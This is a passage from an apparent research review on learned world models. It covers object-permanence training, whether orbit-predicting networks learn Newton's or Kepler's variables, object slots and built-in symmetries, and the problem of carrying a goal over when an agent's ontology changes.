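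| Training scenes | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Moving ball in the probe after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

Training without box masks did at least as well on IntPhys as training with them. Under the two-frame rule, motionless scenes were almost as useful for training as scenes with normal motion, although the predictor trained on them was by far the worst of the three at keeping a moving ball. Scenes with randomly jumping objects produced nearly half the gain. Under the other rule, the jumping scenes did about as well as the motionless ones.

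Another possible explanation is that training on computer-generated scenes makes a predictor more sensitive to the splice in the original IntPhys videos. Scoring these predictors on the repaired IntPhys, which came out a month after Xie and Alanwar's paper, would test this explanation.

The jumping scenes also raise a problem for the belief probe. After training on them, the predictor scored at least 88% on a hidden stationary ball, although no object in those scenes stayed in place. Some of the improvement must come from adapting to the renderer or from copying what was last visible. The result for balls in boxes is more convincing, because none of the three control predictors scored above 30% on it.

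### Does the training transfer?

The box-trained predictor scored 97% after half a second and 85% after 2.9 seconds when the same synthetic boxes had photographic backgrounds behind them. It showed no gain on IntPhys 2, where its accuracy was between 51% and 54%. Adding a memory doesn't clearly help there either. *HERA* (2026) attached one to a frozen V-JEPA 2 and raised accuracy from 52.57% to 54.35%, a difference of about nine video pairs out of 506.

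The task was harder with videos of real hands. Xie and Alanwar added a synthetic coin to videos of people opening and closing their hands. The original encoder no longer represented the coin once the hand closed, so training only the predictor couldn't be enough. When they tried it, the predictor learned the shortcut of predicting a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin was gone before the hand closed.

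They then trained the encoder too and included clips of removed coins. This worked on eight held-out events and mostly worked on four from people who weren't in the training data. Transfer to 39 events from videos of magic tricks was weak, with a score of 56% when the coin was in the hand and about 40% when it had been taken away. The training also lowered accuracy on IntPhys to about 30%, well below chance.

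A much larger project from September 2026 leaves the question of transfer open. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed 150 scene generators with tunnels, screens, drawers, swapped cups and solid barriers, and made 10,000 clips with each. They fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter video model, to continue each clip from just before the important event. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made each video.

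The fine-tuned model came third overall and first among the four models that directly continue a clip. Its rating was 1,680, compared with an average of 1,500 and 1,457 for the next-best of those four. It did best when a screen covered stationary objects and came eighth on collisions. In one test, a turntable carried three cups halfway round with a ball under one of them. The fine-tuned model lifted the correct cup, while a commercial model, Seedance 2.5, revealed the ball under whichever cup was now at the front.

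But the test scenes came from the same 150 generators as the training clips, and no other model had trained on clips from those generators. Zhang and colleagues also left the original Cosmos3-Nano out of the comparison, so the ranking can't show how much the training improved it. To measure transfer, they would need to test the model before and after training, using scenes from generators left out of the training.

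## Does accurate prediction mean that a model has found the right variables?

A model that correctly predicts where a hidden ball will reappear must represent the ball's motion somehow, but not necessarily with the variables a physicist would choose. Planetary orbits are a convenient test case because two different sets of variables predict the same path, and researchers know both sets exactly.

### Two descriptions of one orbit

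In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Kepler's description needs the ellipse's orientation, its size a (half its longest width) and its eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. The planet's distance from the sun is then

distance = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

where θ is the planet's angle from its closest approach. A second rule gives the timing: a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To predict an orbit this way, one fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it.

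Newton's description uses the planet's position, its velocity and a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

acceleration = −GM r / ‖r‖³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, ‖r‖ is its distance, M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. The minus sign means that the pull is towards the sun. If the time step Δt is short, the last two positions are enough for a prediction:

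next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where GM = 1, and the time step is 0.1. In Kepler's description, the planet moves 0.1 radians round the circle, from (1, 0) to (0.995, 0.100). In Newton's description, the next position is calculated from the current position, the previous position (0.995, −0.100) and the acceleration (−1, 0). This gives (2 − 0.995 − 0.01, 0.100), which is also (0.995, 0.100).

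A physicist can convert either description into the other, but a disturbance changes them differently. Suppose an engine raises the planet's speed from 1 to 1.2. Newton's description needs only a new velocity, while in Kepler's the semi-major axis a jumps from 1 to 1.79 and the eccentricity e from 0 to 0.44. A model that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would probably keep predicting something close to the old circle for a while.

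A model can also predict accurately with the wrong law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares inverse-square attraction with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. At radius 1 and speed 1, both produce the same circular motion, so even an endless, noiseless recording of that orbit can't distinguish them. Releasing the planet from rest at radius 2 does, because the initial pull is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. More varied data can therefore rule out the spring law, but it can't decide between Kepler's variables and Newton's, because they describe the same motion for a single planet.

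### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which description a network learns. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained the network to predict the next token from the earlier ones. Its one-step predictions became very accurate, with an error about 6,000 times lower than that of guessing that the planet had not moved.

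The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it further, on a new task) to output the force on each planet. For the planets in our solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces and had it predict the rest. It predicted both the directions and the sizes of these forces poorly.

Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is now the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. When the researchers instead gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

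The network's poor force predictions are solid evidence that it did not readily extend its knowledge of orbits to forces. The variety of formulas is weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' interpretation that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their five samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set. If a network's predictions fit no simple formula, a search through sines, cosines and exponentials will probably return a different bad fit each time.

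Force is also a slightly unfair target, because a network can't work out a planet's mass from its orbit. That mass affects the force on the planet but barely affects its path. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

### The inductive bias probe

To avoid relying on one quantity such as force, Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described earlier, it does not read facts from a latent state. It measures how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task:

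1. Choose a world model to test for, including a rule that says which state each input leads to.
2. Make a small dataset by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1. Inputs that lead to the same state get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues did this 100 times.

No single prediction is right or wrong, because the labels are random. But if the network generalises according to the state, two inputs that lead to the same state should get the same prediction in every copy. Inputs that lead to different states should agree only by chance. This gives two measures:

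- respecting state = how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction
- distinguishing state = 1 − how often two inputs with different states get the same prediction

Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line. Input A is "right" and input B is "right, stay", so both lead to position 2. Input C is "right, right", which leads to position 3. Four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

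| Copy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B agree in three copies out of four, so the first measure is 0.75. A and C disagree in two copies and B and C in one, which is three disagreements out of eight comparisons, so the second measure is 0.375. With random labels, the best possible values are 1 and 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would make these values about 0.5 and 0.75. Both measures are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states.

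For orbits, where states are continuous, they replaced the labels with simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They compared the network with a method that had access to those quantities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### Othello and a line of five positions

The researchers also applied the probe to two settings with a finite number of states. In the first, called a lattice, an agent on a line of up to five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and can't move past the ends. The second is the board game Othello, where the network sees only the list of moves and the state is the full board. The table shows rescaled scores for three of the five network designs. Unlike a transformer, LSTM and Mamba-2 carry a running summary forward from step to step.

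| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

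All the pretrained networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, yet none had a perfect score on either measure. The transformer did worst on the lattice. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training gives transformers no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state. They add this incentive by also training the network to predict its own next latent state.

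In Othello, pretraining made the networks worse at distinguishing boards. Vafa and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks group boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's scores support this explanation. It scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

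Other evidence suggests that these networks do represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work in which linear probes recovered the board from a transformer's latent state. In the same work, altering the latent state along the probes' directions changed the moves the transformer predicted.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) largely reconcile the two findings in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They separated the squares that affect the legal next moves from those that don't, then traced how the network learned about each kind from different parts of the training signal. The network learned only about the first kind from predicting the next move. It still learned about the second kind, though less reliably, because those squares matter for later moves and because the network uses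 the same weights at every point in the game.

Pretraining also helped the networks learn new facts about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more tiles, it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for an untrained one. They also write that networks with better probe scores learn such tasks better, citing correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 without a plus or minus sign. But their published accuracy scores for these tasks give correlations of the same size that are negative, which means that networks with better combined probe scores did worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from an untrained network with an extreme score, but the five pretrained networks alone show no positive relationship either. The probe measures how a network generalises from a hundred random labels, but these results don't show that it predicts how useful the network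 will be.

### Smoothness, stability and locality

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) argues that the orbit result arose because the transformer lacked three general assumptions about the physical world, and that adding them changes which variables it learns. Unlike object slots, these assumptions do not involve objects.

The first is smoothness in space. Each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and training has to arrange the lists into a map. Liu and colleagues tested this map in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released by fitting a linear probe from each token's numbers to its true coordinate. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the true values that it accounts for, was about 0.86, where 1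 would be a perfect map. A circular orbit projected onto this map appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

Smaller experiments with simple waves suggest why. The error in the map, 1 − R², fell with the amount of training data D and rose with the number of bins V, roughly as 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using the coordinates themselves as inputs, instead of bins, removes the problem.

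Liu and colleagues argue that the poor map would prevent the network from computing an inverse-square force, which requires distances. They acknowledge that the network might store positions in a nonlinear form that their probe would miss. It probably does store them in some form, since its predictions are so accurate.

With continuous coordinates, small errors build up when a network makes each prediction from its previous ones. In the first tests, simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space. The researchers built in the second assumption, stability, by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. The network therefore learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size tested.

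Even with both changes, the network did not learn Newton's variables best until the researchers also imposed locality in time by limiting the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. They then used linear probes to look for two sets of variables. The first set contained the size and components of the force, and the second contained the ellipse's two half-widths and a vector that gives its direction and eccentricity.

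| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network therefore mainly learned Kepler's variables when the context was long and Newton's when it was short. The training task was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that a prior that doesn't refer to gravity can affect which ontology a network learns. The difference is one of degree, since an R² of 0.9 means that much of the other description is still easy to decode from the network, and intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

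Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. A designer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen Kepler's variables.

The long-context network isn't necessarily a failure. Liu argues in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that an ellipse-based model is a perfectly valid world model, just as people can predict a ball's flight without solving Newton's equations. That seems right for undisturbed orbits, but the ellipse becomes a poor choice if an engine fires or a third body pulls strongly. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, to encourage networks to learn Newton's variables.

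A context of exactly two positions is also a strong assumption. The researchers chose two because Newton's equation requires that number. The same limit would work very badly for video, where objects often stay out of view for more than two frames. Liu accepts that strict limits are unsuitable for video generation and suggests making only some parts of the network local.

The experiment is also easier than the original one because Liu and colleagues used a single planet, a fixed sun and the same value of GM in every orbit. The force therefore depended only on the planet's current position, and the network never had to infer a mass. They also did not fine-tune the network to output forces or run the inductive bias probe, so their result shows that force is easy to read from the latent state, but not that the network would use it in a new task.

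### Later tests

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning or probing is the more trustworthy test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can corrupt the physics a network has learned. It proposes leaving the network unchanged, fitting a linear probe to it and running symbolic regression on the probe's output. But fine-tuning and probing measure different things, so a network could fail one test and pass the other.

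The version of *From Kepler to Newton* for ICML, a machine learning conference, claims more than its experiments support. Its abstract states that simple, general assumptions are powerful enough to produce the correct model and that "without them, it is impossible to learn". Two papers from November 2026 suggest that there may be other ways to learn the correct model.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens and a long context, but made two changes that use no information about forces or masses. They changed the coordinates to positions relative to the star, and trained the network to predict how its latent state for a planet would change as the planet moved. They then fine-tuned each network on 25 true forces per orbit and scored how well its predicted directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.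 The average score rose from 0.34 for the plain network to 0.54 for the changed one. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the plain network scored 0.27 and the changed one 0.41. The improvement comes from one training run, and the result is still far from Newton's law.

The same study shows that a model can predict positions more accurately while following a physical law less closely. In a separate forecasting test with three training runs, adding the latent-state objective to the network with relative coordinates reduced its average squared position error from 0.20 to 0.14. But the measure of drift in angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, rose from 0.45 to 0.73.

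*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for video models that generate the motion of a hanging object when its support shakes. After further training with an ordinary video objective, a model's output followed the nonlinear law of a pendulum in new cases, although the nonlinear part accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos. The same model could not produce a correct swing from a single frame, which doesn't show velocity. A model can therefore reproduce the law well and still lack the state it needs to apply it.

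All of these experiments require researchers to know the right variables beforehand. Vafa and colleagues had to specify a state before they could test for it, and Liu and colleagues had to know the formulas for force and for an ellipse before they could fit their probes. If a network described orbits with a third set of variables that nobody had thought of, both methods could show that these variables differed from Newton's or Kepler's, but not what they were. A designer who wants to write a goal in terms of a learned model's variables faces the same difficulty.

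## When do built-in objects and symmetries improve a model?

In the orbit experiments, limiting a network to recent positions changed which variables it learned. Researchers can test whether a prior also makes a model more useful by comparing systems with and without it on the same task. Object slots have helped most when an agent has little data and must pick out one object among several, but they have often failed to help when objects touch. The case for building in symmetries is stronger because their advantage persisted in two scaling studies as researchers added computing power.

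### Four agents with object slots

The four agents below learn a world model and use it to choose actions, as Dreamer does, but their latent states include object slots.

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz et al., 2024) describes an agent that learns its slots by slot attention. It first trains the slots on random behaviour, then trains a policy on imagined runs. In four of its eight simulated robot tasks, the target is a red object (or the reddest one in view). In the other four, it is the object whose colour differs from all the others, so the agent has to compare objects before it can act.

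*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called OC-STORM. A person first marks the important objects in a few frames, usually 6 to 12. A frozen, pretrained segmentation network then finds those objects in later frames and produces a vector for each. The world model receives these vectors and a small version of the whole image.

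*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, which learns its slots and its task together, without pretraining. STICA scores each slot for relevance, and its policy attends less to low-scoring slots. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scoring method in COMET, but cautions that the scores measure relevance, not causal effects. COMET plans much as MuZero does, by searching a tree of possible action sequences, except that it predicts slots.

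| Prior | Baseline | Task | Data budget | With prior | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned slots (SOLD) | Dreamer 3 | Four robot tasks, red target | SOLD's pretraining frames count towards its total | 89.4% success | 81.7% |
| Learned slots (SOLD) | Dreamer 3 | Four robot tasks, odd one out | As above | 74.6% success | 33.1% |
| Annotated objects (OC-STORM) | STORM | 26 Atari games | 100,000 frames per game | Mean 134.8%, median 43.8% | Mean 114.2%, median 42.5% |
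| Learned slots (STICA) | Dreamer 3 | Eight 3D navigation tasks | 100,000 steps | Mean return 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Learned slots (STICA) | Dreamer 3 | Pushing a square to a goal | 100,000 steps | 33% success | 16% |
| Pretrained slots (COMET) | UniZero | Eight games and robot tasks | 500,000 to 2 million steps | Higher average score early in training | Lower early on |

On the Atari scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

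SOLD's results suggest that slots mainly help a model choose between objects. When the target was red, Dreamer 3 beat SOLD at pushing it (97% to 83%) and picking it up (97% to 86%). SOLD's big lead came from the odd-one-out tasks. On the simplest, where the arm only had to reach the right object, SOLD succeeded 92% of the time and Dreamer 3 15%.

Mosbach and colleagues also replaced SOLD's slot encoder with an ordinary convolutional one. Success fell from 89% to 55% on the red-target tasks and from 75% to 7% on the others. However, the altered agent is a weak baseline. It picked up the red object only 23% of the time, while Dreamer 3, which also has no slots, did so 97% of the time. The rest of SOLD was designed around slots, so removing them probably does damage that an agent designed without them would avoid.

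OC-STORM's average also overstates its advantage over STORM. It beat STORM on 18 games and lost on seven, but more than half of the 20.6-point gain in the mean comes from one game, *Krull*. Without *Krull*, the gain is between 9 and 10 points. The benefit also depends on the segmentation network. The mean rose from 148% to 186% in the 13 games where that network could reliably find everything important, but only from 81% to 83% in the other 13. The segmentation network had already trained on natural images and STORM had not, so the comparison isn't strictly matched.

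The format of the object information matters too. When STORM received object outlines instead of vectors, its mean score was 107%, slightly below plain STORM's. OC-STORM's object vectors also describe walls and open space badly, so the agent still needs the ordinary image. OC-STORM did better in *Hollow Knight*, a game with much busier graphics, where it learned faster than STORM in most boss fights from about three hours of play.

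STICA learned faster than its rivals on seven of the eight navigation tasks, and its final scores on those tasks matched or beat theirs. On the remaining task, one of the simpler ones, Dreamer 3 scored 19.1 and STICA 13.6. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed the agent's other additions on two tasks, the slot-based world model was only marginally better than a similar one without slots. Most of the gain came from the relevance scores and from policy and value networks that process objects separately. Those components require slots, so slots seem necessary for the result but not sufficient.

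COMET learned fastest and finished highest on two tasks that involve comparing objects by colour or shape. It did about as well as the other agents on a shooting game in which most of the objects matter. It did not beat them at lifting a block, which Vakhitov and colleagues suspect is because its slots sometimes merged the block with the background. COMET also had a head start over UniZero because its slot encoders were pretrained on 300,000 to 1 million images.

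### What goes wrong when objects touch

*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. Its model, DLPWM, describes a scene as a set of particles. Each particle has named numbers for position, depth, size and transparency, plus an unnamed vector for appearance, so DLPWM hardcodes more of its ontology than a slot model does.

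DLPWM reconstructed images about as well as or better than Dreamer 3, and the two predicted 15 steps ahead about equally well. This was true even for combinations of shape and colour that were not in the training data. But policies trained on DLPWM earned less reward than Dreamer 3's at lifting a cube. The arm learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it.

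Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments of contact between the arm and the cube. The numbers for the cube's position, size and appearance should change only when the arm touches it, but they began to shift up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was merely close. The researchers suspect that these errors make the policy unstable. That is plausible, but they trained each version only twice and did not test their proposed remedy of smoothing each object's numbers over time.

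An error in one slot can affect later predictions, because a world model predicts each step from the one before. SOLD and STICA predict 15 steps at a time, so if the slots for a ball and a box swap objects at step 3, the error is part of the input for the remaining 12 steps. In a model that keeps a separate history for each slot, the ball now has the box's past motion, so its predicted path is likely to be wrong. Merging two objects into one slot can be worse. If one slot holds both a gripper and a cube, the model may have no separate record of the cube's position, and later predictions can't recover information missing from the slots.

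Swaps can also mislead a planner that compares imagined outcomes with a picture of the goal. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, use a planner that looks for actions with a low cost:

cost = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ‖²

Here K is the number of slots, ẑₖ is the prediction for slot k, and zₖ is the same slot in the goal picture. Suppose each slot holds one number, and the goal is to have the ball at 0 and the box at 3. If the model predicts this outcome but puts the ball and box in each other's slots, the cost is (9 + 9)/2 = 9 instead of 0, and the planner may reject a plan that reaches the goal.

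To handle swapped slots, a planner can search for the best pairing of slots every time it computes the cost, or designers can train the slots to stay with their objects, as Nazirjonov and colleagues did. STICA's networks ignore the order of the slots, so a swap does little harm. None of these methods separates objects that have merged.

### How good do the slots have to be?

Nazirjonov and colleagues kept the planner and the predictor's design fixed and varied only the slots, using encoders saved at different points in training. In their main task, a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. Planning success rose with how cleanly the slots separated the objects, with a correlation of 0.96, and levelled off once they separated them well. Encoders saved later in training also had more time to learn everything else, so the correlation doesn't prove that cleaner separation caused the improvement.

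Good planning doesn't require a clean division into objects, at least in one task used to compare two kinds of encoder. The planner succeeded 84.7% of the time with clean slots and 74.7% with VideoSAUR, an encoder whose slots split objects up and mix them with the background. Adding readings of the disc's own state and training the predictor to fill in hidden slots raised the success rate with VideoSAUR to 85.3%. But without the readings, the hidden-slot training lowered the success rate with clean slots to 72% when one slot was hidden and to 34% when two were.

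The same study tested whether slots help when the scene changes. With new object colours, the slot model kept the highest success rate. The success rate of DINO-WM, which has no slots but uses features from a similar pretrained network, fell only moderately. LeWM, which learns a single vector for the whole scene from scratch, did very badly. Nazirjonov and colleagues infer that the pretrained features were probably the main source of robustness, since both robust models had them. All three models failed when the objects had new shapes, which change how the objects push against each other.

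In a second task, with a robot arm and a cube, the slot model and DINO-WM were about equally robust. Random actions succeed 48% of the time in that task, so it is a poor test of planning.

### Building in a symmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves the rules of a task the same. If someone rotates a whole scene, everything in it should move as it did before, but in the rotated direction. A network f is equivariant if it always respects such changes:

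f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input and g is the change, such as a rotation. Suppose a ball at (1, 0) is moving up by one unit per step, so its next position is (1, 1). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the ball starts at (0, 1), moves left and arrives at (−1, 1), which is where the same turn takes (1, 1). An equivariant network that predicts the first case correctly automatically predicts the second correctly too. An ordinary network has to learn both cases. It can be trained on randomly rotated copies of its training examples, a method called data augmentation.

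Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on simulated collisions between 3 to 10 rigid objects. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Gravity would normally break the rotational symmetry, so they treated its direction as an input that rotates with the scene. They varied the training computation C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and fitted a curve to each network's error:

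- ordinary transformer: error = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half as large throughout. On these curves, its advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be constant.

The equivariant network also needed fewer distinct training examples. Augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary network made thousands of passes over a small dataset. With plentiful data and a single pass, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still performed better for the same amount of computation.

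The practical advantage may be smaller, because operation counts don't measure how efficiently hardware performs the operations. Two networks with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, and the equivariant software was among the less efficient. According to the fitted curve, an ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, so slow software could cancel much of the equivariant network's advantage.

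Both networks had hardcoded objects. They received the scene already divided into objects and moved each one as a single rigid body. In preliminary tests, this constraint improved the results substantially.

### AlphaFold 3 and later tests

In 2024, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the equivariant design that its predecessor used to build structures and relied on data augmentation instead. According to *Zatom-1* (2026), which describes a model of molecules and materials, AlphaFold 3's success helped persuade many researchers that equivariant networks were slower, harder to train and generally worse. *SimpleFold* (2025) went further and predicted protein structures with general-purpose transformer blocks alone. Its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, was competitive on standard tests.

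These models do very well without built-in rotational symmetry. But they differ from earlier equivariant models in many other ways, so we can't tell from them whether leaving the symmetry out helped.

More direct comparisons have since favoured equivariance. *Zatom-1* reports that an equivariant version of its architecture learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found the largest effect in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million examples. They fitted the error to C^−γ, where C is the amount of computation, so a larger γ means extra computation reduces the error more.

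| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Fall in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More complex features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

In this study the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale, while in Brehmer and colleagues' study it stayed roughly constant. The advantage also grew when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured actual training time, which largely resolves the concern about slow software in this case. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation stopped the plain network from overfitting but left γ at about 0.14, and eSEN's lead kept growing.

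Symmetry may not fully explain the results, however, because the networks also differ in other ways. GemNet-OC, for instance, combines information from four atoms at a time, which may be why it improved faster than EGNN. The comparison also leaves out ordinary transformers, the kind of general-purpose design Sutton argues for, because they became unstable when the researchers scaled them up for this task.

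*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) uses a transformer for a similar task. It adds a training objective that encourages the latent states to be equivariant, and reports better scaling than with data augmentation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had tried a penalty for errors on rotated molecules and found no improvement in γ, but their penalty applied to the network's outputs and worked much like augmentation. Encouraging equivariance in the latent states is a compromise between hardcoding and learning, because the designers choose the symmetry but the network has to learn it.

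### Does the Bitter Lesson apply?

The slot results don't contradict Sutton's essay. Most of the gains come from runs of about 100,000 steps or from early in training, where Sutton would also expect an advantage. SOLD's lead on the odd-one-out tasks is large enough that it might last with far more data, but Mosbach and colleagues didn't test that.

The symmetry results are harder to reconcile with the essay, since the advantage of built-in symmetry lasted over a thousandfold range of computation in one study and grew in the other. But the amounts of computation were small. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used. Their result is good evidence for building symmetry into a physics model of moderate size, but weak evidence about much larger models.

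Symmetries may also hold up better than built-in objects because they can be exactly true. Rotating a collision along with the direction of gravity never changes the physics, so an equivariant network rules out only wrong answers. With built-in objects, the encoder has to infer how to divide every frame. If it divides a frame incorrectly, as when COMET's slots merged a block with the background, the model can lose the information it needs to reach the right answer. Training the predictor longer won't recover information that a frozen encoder has discarded.

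These studies leave out several important comparisons. None of them trains matched models with and without slots on anything close to the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2. Đukić and colleagues reported better data efficiency, but only against other systems that also used slots. None of the studies compares AlphaFold 3 with an equivariant version trained with the same data and compute, so its success doesn't show whether the design change was an improvement. The slot agents learned in games and simulations that supplied the reward, so their scores don't show whether slots make a goal such as "keep the ball in the box" easier to specify.

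## What happens to a goal when the model it was written in is replaced?

Suppose the designers of the box robot replace its hand-written model with one trained on video. The goal was for in(ball, box) to be true at every moment, but the new model's state is a list of unnamed numbers. The new model may predict the ball's movements far better than the old one, but the code that checks the goal no longer has an in(ball, box) value to read.

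In general terms, a specified goal is a function U that gives a value to every state of an ontology O₀:

U: O₀ → ℝ

The agent now describes the world with a different ontology, O₁. U accepts only states of O₀, so the value of a state in O₁ is undefined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and notes that an agent must resolve it before it can plan. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new ontology may not contain them.

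The designers need a new function U′ on O₁ that values the same facts in the world. If s₀(w) is the old description of a situation w and s₁(w) is the new one, they want

U′(s₁(w)) = U(s₀(w))

for every situation that the old model described correctly. Accurate prediction doesn't provide U′, since even two models that predict equally well can use different variables, as with Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit.

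### When the variable survives, and when it doesn't

Some changes of model do not harm the goal. Pärnpuu (2016) argues in a philosophy master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, that ontology identification is several problems of very different difficulty. The easiest cases have a bridge law, a rule that connects a term in one theory to a term in another. The molecular theory of heat, for example, links the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. A goal about temperature can survive the move to a molecular model if the designers replace the word "temperature" with the formula for it.

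A bridge law can be as simple as a weighted sum. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat an ontology as a list of features and a goal as a weighted sum of those features. They prove that a model with different features can still represent the goal if a linear map turns its features into the person's, consistently with the person's beliefs about their observations. With the rotated code for the ball, for example, a goal that gives one point per unit of height becomes an equivalent goal with weights of −0.71 and +0.71 on the two numbers.

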